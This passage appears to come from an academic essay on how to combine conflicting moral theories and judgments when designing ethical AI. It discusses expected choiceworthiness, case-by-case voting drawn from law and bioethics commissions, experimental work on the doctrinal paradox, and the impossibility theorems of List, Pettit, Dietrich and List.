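Choosing Y or Z instead does not help, because 70 per cent of the group reject that theory's verdict when it disagrees with the other two. The group can rule out this outcome only if more than half its members support the chosen theory. No theory has that much support among professional philosophers. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) cites a survey in which 32 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, 31 per cent favoured deontology, which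 judges them by duties and prohibitions, and 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which looks to character. If these philosophers voted on a theory, virtue ethics would win by five points and govern every case, although 63 per cent of them preferred another theory.

### Keeping every theory and giving it a weight

The alternative, as in the imaginary moral parliament, is to keep all the theories and let each have some influence. Philosophers write c(t) for a person's credence in theory t, and t(a) for the score that theory t gives to action a, which they call its choiceworthiness. They have compared three rules:

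- My Favourite Theory: follow the theory with the highest credence.
- My Favourite Option: choose the action that is most likely to be right, which is the one with the most credence behind it.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness: for each action, multiply c(t) by t(a), add up the results for all the theories, and choose the action with the highest total.

If c(t) is the share of a group that endorses theory t, My Favourite Theory is a plurality vote on theories. In the other two rules, the theories act as voters on the options. Under My Favourite Option, each theory's whole weight goes to the action it ranks highest. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the group multiplies the score each theory gives every action by that theory's weight.

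All three rules can disagree. Suppose the hospital can release a patient's full record, release nothing, or release a short summary.

| | Weight | Full record | Nothing | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory X | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Theory Y | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Theory Z | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Weight of theories ranking it first | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 4 | 6 | 8.4 |

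My Favourite Theory selects releasing the full record, My Favourite Option selects releasing nothing, and maximising expected choiceworthiness selects releasing the summary, which no theory ranks first. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend compromises of this kind. In one of their cases, Susan can give a medicine to a human, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between the two. They think she should split it, because she knows that this is only slightly wrong, while each of the other choices has an even chance of being right and an even chance of being deeply wrong.

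Maximising expected choiceworthiness also keeps some of the coherence that made a theory attractive. If the weights and scores are fixed, every action has a single total, so the group cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. My Favourite Option can produce such a cycle because it is majority voting with theories in place of people.

Defenders of My Favourite Theory include Gustafsson and Torpman (2014). The usual objection is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.6 and gives a bold action a score of 5 and a cautious one a score of 4. Another has a weight of 0.4 and gives the bold action 1 and the cautious one 4. Following My Favourite Theory means taking the bold action, which gains one unit on the leading theory's scale but loses three on the other's. The cautious action has the higher expected choiceworthiness, at 4 compared with 3.4. But the objection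 assumes that a unit means the same thing in both theories, which defenders can deny.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) gives up the earlier position because of an argument that does not need this assumption. Suppose a person divides their credence equally between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. If the first theory gains, they will face the choice just described. If the second gains, they will face the same choice with the theories' roles reversed. My Favourite Theory requires the bold action either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the new argument will favour it, so the expected score of always being bold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The result is the same if the second theory is true. Always being cautious scores 4 on both theories, so the person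 knows in advance that it is better, according to both, than what My Favourite Theory requires.

Groups face a similar problem. Suppose X and Y have equal chances of winning a theory vote, and the group will then face both of these choices. If X wins, the group is bold in the case that suits X and cautious in the other, for a total of 9 on X's scale and 5 on Y's. If Y wins, the totals are reversed. Before the vote, each side's expected total is 7. An agreement to be cautious in both cases would give each side 8, so a theory vote can leave everyone with a lower expected total than a compromise would.

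### Putting theories on a common scale

Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option and several other methods that avoid comparing units across theories fail in the same way. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this failure only if there is a non-arbitrary exchange rate between theories, which Gustafsson doubts. For example, suppose a policy makes everyone in a population of a million one unit better off. It adds a million units of value under total utilitarianism, which values the sum of well-being, but only one under average utilitarianism, which values the average. If the units count equally, average utilitarianism has almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate looks arbitrary.

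Some methods rescale the theories' scores instead. Takeshita and colleagues trained three language models, one each on data about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue, and combined their outputs. Where a theory only ranks actions, their method scores each action by the number of actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. It then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, so that no theory has more influence just because its numbers are bigger. They weighted the three theories equally, reasoning that philosophers divide almost evenly among them.

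The drawback of rescaling depends on the set of actions used to measure the spread. An earlier proposal used a broad, representative set, so that some choices could still matter more than others under a given theory. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose and used only the available actions. A theory under which those actions differ little then has as much influence as one under which one of them is catastrophic.

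Without rescaling, a theory with extreme scores can decide the outcome even if it has little weight. Suppose the hospital example included a fourth theory with a weight of only 0.01, with the other weights reduced slightly to make room. If this theory scored the summary at −1,000 and the other two options at zero, the summary's total would fall from 8.4 to about −1.7, and the hospital would release nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. It is worse in a group than when one person deliberates alone, because a small faction could win by overstating how much is at stake. The hospital must therefore either discard some information about stakes or find a reason to trust the numbers it has.

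### When a theory splits

Whoever draws up the list of theories can affect which one wins a vote, a problem that the weighted methods largely avoid. If the survey had asked virtue ethicists to choose between two versions of their view, and they had divided evenly, each version would have had 18.5 per cent and consequentialism would have come first, even though no one had switched theories. Robinson notes that even people who all accepted consequentialism would be unlikely to agree on which version is right, so its vote could be split in the same way.

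Splitting a theory does not cause this problem when the theories vote on options. If theory X's 40 per cent is split equally between two versions that favour the same action, that action still has 40 per cent support. The expected totals also stay the same if both versions keep X's scores.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed a test under which two versions count as one theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice where the versions have different implications. MacAskill replied with the case of someone almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Because this person is unsure how much more such benefits matter, they divide their credence among many versions, each with less credence than utilitarianism. These versions may imply different choices in some future case, so they count as separate theories under the test.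 Under My Favourite Theory, the person must then follow utilitarianism even when every version of prioritarianism implies a different choice.

Gustafsson answers that if these versions clearly belong together, there must be a better test that groups them together, and My Favourite Theory could use it. This answer may satisfy one person thinking alone, but a group would have to agree on the test before the vote, and its members could usually see which theory each test would favour.

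### Weights that depend on the situation

The methods described so far give a theory the same weight in every case. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an AI system should adjust the weights to its circumstances. They start with the share of people who endorse each theory, then lower a theory's weight for an action if the theory is unreliable there. For example, a system short of time or computing power may forecast consequences badly, which matters more for utilitarianism than for a simple rule.

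Szabo and Modgil give the example of a small firefighting robot called FROBO, in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Under utilitarianism, which has a weight of 0.6, the left room scores 1 and the right 0, because the robot predicts that the blockade will last. Under a deontological rule about people in immediate danger, with a weight of 0.4, the left room scores 0 and the right 3. Szabo and Modgil rate the reliability of the utilitarian forecast for the left room at 0.1, which cuts utilitarianism's weight for that room to 0.2 and raises deontology's to 0.8. The left room then totals 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. Without the adjustment, the left room would have totalled 0.6, and the robot would still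 have saved the patient.

In a second example, the adjustment does change the choice. Two-level utilitarianism replaces the deontological rule. Under this theory, the robot follows a rule where there is one and otherwise calculates consequences. A rule about saving lives covers the patient, but the robot must calculate the value of the insulin. Its computing power is now so limited that the rule is reliable but none of its calculations are.

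| | Left room (insulin): weight | Left room: score | Right room (patient): weight | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, yet the robot goes to the right. This violates the simplest, or weak, form of the Pareto principle, applied to theories instead of people. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate the principle, including maximising expected choiceworthiness with either of the two adjustment formulas they propose.

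They interpret this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not regard it as a defect. They give the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where, as they describe it, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because women applied more often to departments that were hard to enter. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments, and their weights differ between the rooms just as the share of applications to each department differed between women and men.

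The Berkeley case explains the arithmetic, but it does not support the robot's choice. The overall rate at Berkeley was misleading about how departments treated women, and the rates within departments were more informative. By analogy, one should trust the comparison within each theory, and both theories favour the insulin.

The reversal also depends on each theory's zero point. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the left room gets 4 and the right room gets 3, so the left room still scores one unit higher. If each theory had the same weight for both rooms, this change would raise both totals equally and could not affect the choice. Because the weights differ between rooms, the left room now totals 4 and the right room 3, and the robot saves the insulin. The method therefore requires the theories to share a zero as well as a unit.

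Szabo and Modgil are right that the robot should not rely on a bad forecast. Both theories rank the insulin first because the robot predicts a long blockade, so their agreement is only as reliable as that prediction. But the robot could estimate the chance that the blockade will end soon and use it to rescore the rooms under each theory. If the chance is high enough, the theories may favour the patient without being overruled. A robot with little computing power may manage only a rough estimate, but the reliability score of 0.1 is also rough.

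Adjusting the forecast would also leave the weight of people's votes unchanged. Under Szabo and Modgil's method, the 60 per cent who endorse act utilitarianism have only 13 per cent of the weight when the robot scores the patient's room, because of a reliability score that nobody voted on. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents ought to use either of their formulas, and leave that question to further philosophical work.

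## Voting on each case separately

A committee that votes only on verdicts doesn't need to choose a moral theory, give theories weights or agree on a list of questions. It considers one request and decides whether the system may disclose the data. The majority's view of that request always prevails, whereas under the other two procedures the committee can do what most of its members think is wrong in the case before it. Mistakes also tend to stay small, since a bad verdict affects only one patient unless someone treats it as a precedent.

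The best-known defence of settling cases without settling theories comes from law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that judges who disagree about liberty and equality can still decide cases together by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper justification open. For example, four judges might all have voted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court has since overturned. One might think that courts should respect their precedents, another that the ruling protected women's equality, another that it protected privacy, and the last that abortion bans do little to save fetuses in practice.

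Sunstein's example of an institution working this way is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people wanted the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to crime rates. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences, with specific reasons for any departures. Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission, later explained why it had not worked out a rational scheme: "The short answer to that is: we couldn't." Sunstein admits that past sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, which the guidelines would then have preserved.

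Sunstein gives several arguments for such agreements. When a group adopts a theory, everyone who holds a different one loses all the later disputes in which the two conflict. If the group decides only a single case, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", and can comply without giving up their convictions. A group without a theory can also change its mind more easily. A court might once compare homosexual relationships with incest and later find the comparison bizarre, but a complete theory of equality, adopted early, could have kept the law from changing. Sunstein adds that any theory simple enough to cover all of free speech or property will miss some of the values at stake, and that judges have little time to work one out. *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg, 2019) extends the method to political philosophy, as a way for a society to keep making progress while its members disagree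 about the ideal.

Some of Sunstein's reasons apply mainly to courts, which lack a democratic mandate to impose a theory and must accept most past decisions as given. Sunstein sees no objection to high-level theories in democratic politics, and credits them with a part in the New Deal and the women's movement. Sunstein's argument is therefore stronger for a hospital committee, which resembles a court, than for a vote of the whole public. Sunstein also defends agreement among judges on both a verdict and a low-level reason for it, which lies somewhere between a vote on verdicts alone and a vote on principles.

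### A commission that agreed on cases

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin made a similar argument for ethics, based on their work in the 1970s with the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Jonsen was one of its eleven commissioners, and Toulmin was on its staff. Congress had asked the commission to recommend when researchers could experiment on people, including children and prisoners.

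Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls that many onlookers expected chaos from the commission, and that one joked about settling eternal principles by six votes to five. The commissioners were five scientists and six lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, but they never split along that line. They took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They almost always came close to agreement, even on details such as how to obtain consent for research on five-year-olds. They diverged only when explaining their reasons, with the Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

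Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were surer of their shared judgments than of the principles that supposedly supported them. On this view, Catholic ethical principles connect a Catholic's moral judgments to the rest of Catholic belief but do not make those judgments more certain. The best argument for voting on verdicts is probably that if members know what to do in a case better than they know why, a vote on the reasons draws on their less reliable opinions. Toulmin's view also gives the casuists an answer to Mongin's charge of spurious unanimity, since disagreement about the reasons casts little doubt on a verdict that never depended on them.

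Toulmin adds that rules can do harm when officials have no discretion. In a case he saw on television, a disabled woman ran a telephone answering service from her bedside because her benefits did not cover her rent and food. The Social Security office cut her benefits and told her to repay some of the money, and she later killed herself. The reporter called for another rule to prevent such cases. Toulmin thought the office should have been free to bend its existing rules.

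Jonsen and Toulmin developed these ideas in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), which defends casuistry, the practice of reasoning from case to case, against what they call the "tyranny of principles". The commission's record supports only part of their account because, as Toulmin acknowledges, the commissioners did not always agree on cases. The National Commission's *Research on the Fetus* includes the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner David W. Louisell*, in which Louisell disagreed with the recommendations themselves, not just with the reasons for them.

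The commission began working on principles well before the end of its life. Congress had required it to identify them, as Jonsen recalls in *The Birth of the Belmont Report*. According to an oral history by HHS, the US health department, the commission started planning this work early and held a four-day retreat about halfway through its life. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) dates the retreat to February 1976. One commissioner proposed seven principles there, and Toulmin himself suggested adding the protection of the weak. Another commissioner reduced the eight to beneficence, freedom and justice. The commission's recommendations on children came 19 months later, in September 1977. By then, five commissioners had argued that research on children could bring the principles into conflict and that the commission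 should try to balance them.

*The Belmont Report* (1979), the commission's final statement of its principles, contradicts Toulmin's view of what principles are for. It describes them as general judgments that "serve as a basic justification" for particular ones.

Yet the commissioners had agreed on little more than the names of the principles. Tom Beauchamp, who took over the drafting from Toulmin, told HHS that when he asked the staff director what the three principles meant, the director was not sure, and was not sure that the commission knew either. According to Nagai and colleagues, "freedom" had become "respect for persons", which the staff wanted to define as respect for autonomy, but many commissioners refused. In a 2004 interview with HHS, Toulmin said the commissioners had been "too easily satisfied" with formulating the principles and had not thought enough about how to balance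 them.

The commission shows that people can make detailed recommendations without sharing a moral theory, or even an exact understanding of their principles, but not that they could do so without any principles. The commissioners also reached agreement by talking for years, which a committee that only counts votes would not do. Most of their recommendations were rules for whole classes of cases. A recommendation about consent for five-year-olds, for example, covers thousands of children the commissioners never discussed, so it is closer to a principle than to a verdict on a single case.

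### Treating like cases differently

Suppose two patients of the hospital are unconscious. One patient's husband asks the system for a list of her medicines, and the other patient's unmarried partner makes the same request. The cases are otherwise identical. Member 1 of the committee would release both lists. Member 2 thinks that marriage gives the husband a right that the partner lacks. Member 3 would release neither list, but agrees with member 1 that marriage makes no difference.

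| | Are the cases morally alike? | Release to the husband? | Release to the partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. If the committee votes on both requests and on whether the cases are alike, it contradicts itself by holding that they are alike while permitting disclosure in one and forbidding it in the other. If it votes only on the two requests, it meets the requirement of collective consistency, since releasing one list and withholding another are logically compatible. It meets the requirement only because it has not voted on whether the cases are alike.

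Anyone who thinks marriage is irrelevant can still see the problem. The partner could ask each member whether it matters that the couple never married, and two of the three would say no. Yet the committee's verdicts match those of member 2, who distinguishes the cases for a reason the other two reject.

The same thing can happen when almost everyone agrees that the cases are alike. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 49 would release both lists, 49 would release neither, and 2 would release only the husband's. The group gives the husband his list by 51 votes to 49 and refuses the partner by 51 to 49, although 98 of the 100 see no moral difference between the cases. With these three camps, a group that votes case by case will treat the two cases differently unless a majority would release both lists or a majority would release neither. The group could treat them alike by overruling a two-vote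 majority in one case, but the votes give no basis for choosing which case.

The verdicts also don't settle the next case. If a third patient's adult daughter asks for a list, the committee's record fits two rules equally well. She would get the data under a rule that only legal relatives may have it, but not under a rule that only spouses may. Collecting more verdicts may still leave most cases undecided. If ten yes-or-no features matter, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and verdicts on a hundred of them leave 924 undecided. Any set of answers to those 924 is logically compatible with the record. Developers who train an AI model on people's ratings of individual answers face a similar problem, because the model must extend the ratings to cases that nobody rated.

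### Following precedent and drawing distinctions

Courts deal with both problems by reasoning from precedent. As Sunstein describes it, the judge starts from a settled case, notes what it has in common with the new one, finds a low-level principle that explains the earlier result, and applies that principle to the new case. The hospital committee could do the same. If it has already released the husband's list and treats that decision as settled, it only has to ask whether the partner's case is relevantly different. Members 1 and 3 say it isn't, so the partner gets the list too, although member 3 thinks neither should have had one.

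If the partner had asked first, however, the committee would have refused, and precedent would then have required it to refuse the husband too. The committee treats the two alike in either case, but the order of the requests determines whether it grants or refuses both. The same problem arises when a group tries to settle principles and verdicts together.

Sunstein defends precedent on practical grounds. Following it discourages prejudice, lets people rely on a court's earlier decisions, saves time, and gives judges who disagree about theory a starting point. Most of these reasons also apply to an ethics committee. But if the committee's first verdict was wrong, following precedent repeats the mistake, and voting case by case no longer keeps mistakes small. A committee can overrule its own precedent, provided that it says so and is prepared to tell the husband that his list should have stayed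 private.

*Equity and Principles* also suggests when a group can do without rules. In early Rome, a small body of priests called pontiffs judged disputes without citing rules or giving reasons, and Toulmin thinks this worked because the citizens trusted them and shared their ideas of fairness. As the city grew, the pontiffs could no longer hear every case, and the junior judges who joined them did not have the same trust, so the law needed rules to keep their decisions consistent. A hospital committee that meets monthly may be able to work like the pontiffs, but a system that answers thousands of requests a day cannot.

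*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test using precedent and argues that the discursive dilemma does not prove that groups have minds separate from their members' minds. It concludes that research on combining judgments is about how to design institutions. If so, the partner's complaint is about the committee's rules, and the committee can answer it by changing them.

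One such change would require the committee to state and vote on a distinction whenever it treats similar cases differently. In the partner's case, the distinction is marriage. The committee rejects it by two votes to one and then has to reconsider one of its verdicts.

The requirement works less well when members distinguish the cases for different reasons. Suppose all three members would release the husband's list and withhold the partner's. One thinks that marriage matters, another that the partner seems evasive, and the third that the partner's list reveals a more sensitive condition. Each distinction fails by two votes to one, although everyone agrees that the cases differ. This is the discursive dilemma again, with distinctions in place of premises. The committee can avoid it by voting only on whether the cases differ, but then it has no shared reason to give the partner for the refusal.

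Even judges who reason carefully by analogy can disagree about which differences matter. In a Kentucky case that Sunstein discusses, a court had to decide whether a ban on selling babies applied to paying a surrogate mother. The judges compared the two practices without appealing to a general theory, and they disagreed. The majority thought surrogacy was different, because the child would not exist without the contract and the surrogate might be under less pressure than a poor parent with a baby to sell. The dissenters thought it carried all the dangers of ordinary baby-selling.

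### What agreement without shared reasons is worth

A defender of voting on verdicts can also accept some inconsistency so that people who disagree can live together. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, gives the example of the Warnock Committee, which advised the British government on research using human embryos. It recommended allowing such research until 14 days after fertilisation and forbidding it after that. Someone who thinks that an embryo has the moral status of an adult would forbid research on both day 13 and day 15, and someone who cares mainly about the medical benefits might allow it on both. Neither has to see an important difference between the two days, but the recommendation treats them differently. Each side got part of what it wanted, and the committee could recommend a single policy.

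Benjamin calls this a compromise because the members who knowingly accepted it kept their own moral views and could go on arguing for them. The hospital committee, by contrast, can reach its pattern of verdicts without any member proposing it as a compromise. It could still openly adopt the pattern as one, but it would have to explain to the partner why the burden should fall on them.

Agreement on a result has practical value too. Benjamin cites Morris Abram and Susan Wolf's account of a later bioethics body, the President's Commission, which Abram chaired. They argued that a commission that can only persuade needs to be nearly unanimous, and that its agreement is more persuasive when its members start from different views.

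But agreement can hide what people disagree about. Most members of the President's Commission would not say that people have a right to health care, while its staff wanted to, so the two sides settled on describing a societal obligation to provide access. One critic thought this took away the language that people without care could use to demand it. Another thought the commission should have set out the competing theories of justice and asked society to choose. Benjamin concludes that when deep differences underlie a policy dispute, a commission does better to point them out than to cover them with an empty recommendation. Agreement without shared reasons is therefore most useful when the verdict is specific enough to act on, as the 14-day limit was.

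### Which procedure people choose

Psychologists have tested whether people prefer to vote on reasons or on conclusions, mostly with examples about jobs. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (Bonnefon, 2007), 1,092 people read about seven company administrators who were filling a post that required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the candidate was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. She therefore gets the post if the administrators vote on each criterion separately, but not if they vote once on the whole profile.

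Bonnefon assigned each participant to one of four versions of the story. The post was either coveted or unwanted. The second criterion was either speaking three languages or having strong experience in team management, which young people are less likely to have. Participants rated on a five-point scale which procedure they agreed with more. The table shows how many preferred separate votes on the criteria.

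| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Post nobody wanted | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted post | 50% | 52% |

Across the four groups, this comes to about 44 per cent. People were more willing to vote on the criteria when doing so gave the candidate something desirable. But their preferences depended most on how simple each procedure seemed. Most participants found a single vote on the profile simpler, and ratings of simplicity explained about 16 per cent of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5 per cent for the desirability of the post and 0.5 per cent for the choice of criteria. Bonnefon always described the single vote first, which may have favoured it.

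In a second paper, some participants changed procedures when the wording changed. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, asked 260 people to decide from seven experts' opinions whether an employee was "competent and motivated". A majority of the experts accepted each description, but only two accepted both. Sixty-one per cent of participants followed the separate majorities and said yes. After two short unrelated tasks, the same participants saw the same pattern of votes with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated". This time only 45 per cent followed the separate majorities, which now counted against the employee.

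Another 244 people judged whether an employee was "competent *or* motivated". Neither description won a majority among the seven experts, but five of them accepted at least one. Fifty-seven per cent of participants followed those five experts when the words were positive, and 44 per cent when they were negative. In both experiments, people leaned towards whichever procedure favoured the employee. Bonnefon suggests that they were trying to avoid wrongly denying someone a good description or wrongly giving them a bad one, which worried them more than the opposite errors. Personality tests for kindness, concern for equity and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict who would switch procedures. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have affected the results, although Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

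People with unpopular opinions may have a different reason to prefer voting on conclusions. In a scenario-based survey that took account of prevailing social norms, minority opinions that went against a norm were more likely to win support under the conclusion-based procedure, probably because it doesn't require voters to reveal their reasons. In ethics, someone may share the majority's verdict on religious grounds that they would rather not explain, or reject it on grounds that would offend colleagues. But Pettit's worry about prejudice concerns this same privacy, which also protects voters with bad reasons.

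Sekiguchi's *Procedural preferences between majority and supermajority rules in judgment aggregation* reports a further experiment in which people also rated a supermajority rule. They favoured it more in scenarios where its result differed from those of both majority procedures.

Experience with the procedures may also change what people think of them. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, reviews research in which juries that discussed the facts before the verdict seemed to work more carefully and were more satisfied, and mock jurors who did so were happier with the decision even if they disagreed with it. Bonnefon noticed while testing materials that many people could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly. People may therefore prefer a single vote partly because they do not understand the alternative.

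These findings apply only partly to ethics. The employer had already fixed the criteria for the job, so nobody had to decide whether youth or languages should matter, whereas an ethics committee may disagree about which criteria matter. The participants in Bonnefon's experiments were also combining other people's opinions about a stranger, and had no convictions of their own to defend. Members of an ethics committee often have such convictions, and may be even more inclined to favour the procedure that gives the result they want. The experiments also concerned one decision at a time, so they don't show whether people would still prefer a single vote on the conclusion after seeing a committee give one patient's husband what it refused another patient's partner.

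## Why no voting rule avoids every failure

Each procedure so far has gone wrong for some combination of opinions, so it is natural to look for a better way of counting the same votes. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that a large family of voting rules contains no such method. Their theorem covers any group that judges at least two separate claims, such as "the hospital can presume consent" (p) and "disclosure would prevent serious harm" (q), together with the claim that both are true. They assume that every member is fully rational. For each claim, a member accepts either the claim or its negation, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the rest of their judgments. The group's judgments must meet the same standard, and the voting rule must meet three further conditions:

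- Universality: the rule gives an answer for every combination of opinions that rational members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who casts which vote, so two members could swap ballots without changing the result.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. If exactly the same members accept two claims, the group must accept both or neither.

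The first half of systematicity is issuewise independence. Majority voting meets all three conditions, and so do rules that require two-thirds of the votes or a unanimous vote. But no rule that meets them always gives the group complete and consistent judgments.

The original hospital committee shows how the proof works. Members 1 and 2 accept p, members 1 and 3 accept q, and members 2 and 3 think that at least one of the two conditions fails. Each of these three claims has two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the committee must accept all three claims or reject all three, however many votes a claim needs. If it accepts them, it holds that both conditions are met and that at least one of them isn't. If it rejects them, it denies p, denies q, and denies that either condition fails, which is also a contradiction.

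The proof extends to larger committees with an odd number of members by adding people two at a time, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so the totals stay equal. In a committee with an even number of members, the members may split equally over whether both conditions are met, and the rule must then accept both sides of that question or neither.

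Giving up anonymity doesn't help much. Later theorems that List reviews do without it, and the rules that survive are mostly dictatorships, in which one fixed member's judgments always become the group's. To see why, suppose that on the hospital committee members 1 and 2 can carry any question when they agree, and so can members 1 and 3. If members 1 and 2 carry consent and members 1 and 3 carry harm, a consistent group must disclose, although only member 1 is in favour. If every question follows the same rule, member 1 can then carry any question alone. In a larger group, repeating this argument shrinks the winning coalition to one person.

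Suppose a group accepts whatever all its members accept. If the questions are densely enough connected, issuewise independence then leads to dictatorship, even if the group may use a different method for each question. Restricting the vote to judgments about what must or may be so does not avoid this result. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) derive dictatorship from a single proposition and repeated uses of "necessarily", given a suitable structure of possible situations.

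### What the totals leave out

In a 2004 paper, List and Pettit explain where the trouble comes from. Under anonymity and issuewise independence, the group's answer can depend only on how many people accept each claim. Compare the original committee with this one:

| | Can the hospital presume consent? (p) | Would disclosure prevent serious harm? (q) | May the system disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
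| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The totals are the same as before, but now every member breaks the hospital's own rule, so nobody would expect a coherent decision from them. Yet a method that uses only the totals has to give both committees the same answer, because the totals don't show whether the members reasoned well.

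One response is to keep the conditions and accept that they lead to paradox. Another, which the mathematician Donald Saari defended for votes on preferences, is to stop expecting rational results from a method that ignores whether its inputs are rational. Saari's response is attractive in ethics because how a person connects consent, harm and disclosure is a large part of their moral reasoning, and counting votes on each question separately discards those connections. But a method that uses them lets a member's answer to one question affect the group's answer to another, and members can exploit that.

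### Six conditions that cannot hold together

Systematicity is an easy condition to reject, since a group may have good reason to treat some questions differently from others. The theorem that Dietrich and List published in 2026 does not require it, and it covers answers that are numbers or grades as well as yes and no. It has six conditions. Universality, anonymity and issuewise independence are the same as before, and the others are:

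- Collective rationality: the group answers every question, and its answers are consistent.
- Pairwise neutrality: when the group splits into two camps, each united behind a full set of answers, the content of the answers does not decide which camp wins. A camp that wins would still have won if the two camps had swapped answers.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches to the group's own set of answers, the group's answers stay the same.

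No rule meets all six if the problem is "non-simple". A problem is non-simple if some combination of answers to three or more questions is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one of the answers is dropped. The hospital's problem is non-simple because "yes" on consent, "yes" on harm and "no" on disclosure form such a combination. Suppose instead that the committee votes on whether a relative may see a patient's full record and whether the relative may see a summary, and everyone agrees that a person entitled to the record is entitled to the summary. The only inconsistent combination, "yes" to the record and "no" to the summary, involves just two questions, so the problem is simple and majority voting is safe.

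In Dietrich and List's numerical example, three experts forecast a country's economy and agree that GDP equals output per worker times the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 | 3,016 |

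In each expert's row, multiplying the forecasts for output and workers gives the GDP forecast, but in the last two rows it does not. Multiplying the medians gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, and multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion. An ethics committee could get the same kind of mismatch if it scored the likelihood and severity of a harm and multiplied them to get the expected harm.

Dietrich and List think universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality are hard to give up, but issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity are more open to question. Under issuewise independence, only members' votes on disclosure can count when the group decides whether the system should disclose, which is odd because their opinions about consent and harm seem relevant too.

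The two kinds of plurality voting from section one violate different conditions. In the seven-member committee, issuewise plurality accepts consent and harm but rejects disclosure, a combination that contradicts the hospital's rule. Global plurality, which resembles a theory vote, avoids the contradiction and meets every condition except issuewise independence.

Members could also rank the possible sets of answers and compare them two at a time, instead of each naming a favourite. This can go wrong even when voting question by question would have been fine, as another example from List and Pettit shows. Applied to the hospital, it has three members ranking the possible findings:

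| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Neither condition met | Only consent | Only harm | Both |
| Member B | Only harm | Neither condition met | Only consent | Both |
| Member C | Only consent | Only harm | Neither condition met | Both |

If the members vote on each condition according to their first choices, both conditions fail by two votes to one, which is consistent with their unanimous opposition to disclosure. But if they compare whole findings, different majorities prefer "neither" to "only consent", "only consent" to "only harm", and "only harm" to "neither". This is Condorcet's paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow generalised in 1951. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, every method of combining rankings must sometimes produce an incoherent ranking, override a unanimous preference, or let other options affect how the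 group ranks a pair, unless one person dictates the result. A group that votes on whole findings to escape the discursive dilemma is therefore subject to Arrow's theorem.

### How members can gain by misreporting

The best reason to require issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity is that they prevent manipulation. In Dietrich and List's sense, a member can manipulate the answer to a question if the group's answer would differ from the member's own after an honest vote, and the member can bring it closer by misreporting some opinion. Their second theorem states that any rule that accepts every combination of opinions and can never be manipulated must meet both conditions. For example, if the group's answer on disclosure depends on what members say about consent, someone will sometimes be able to change it by lying about consent.

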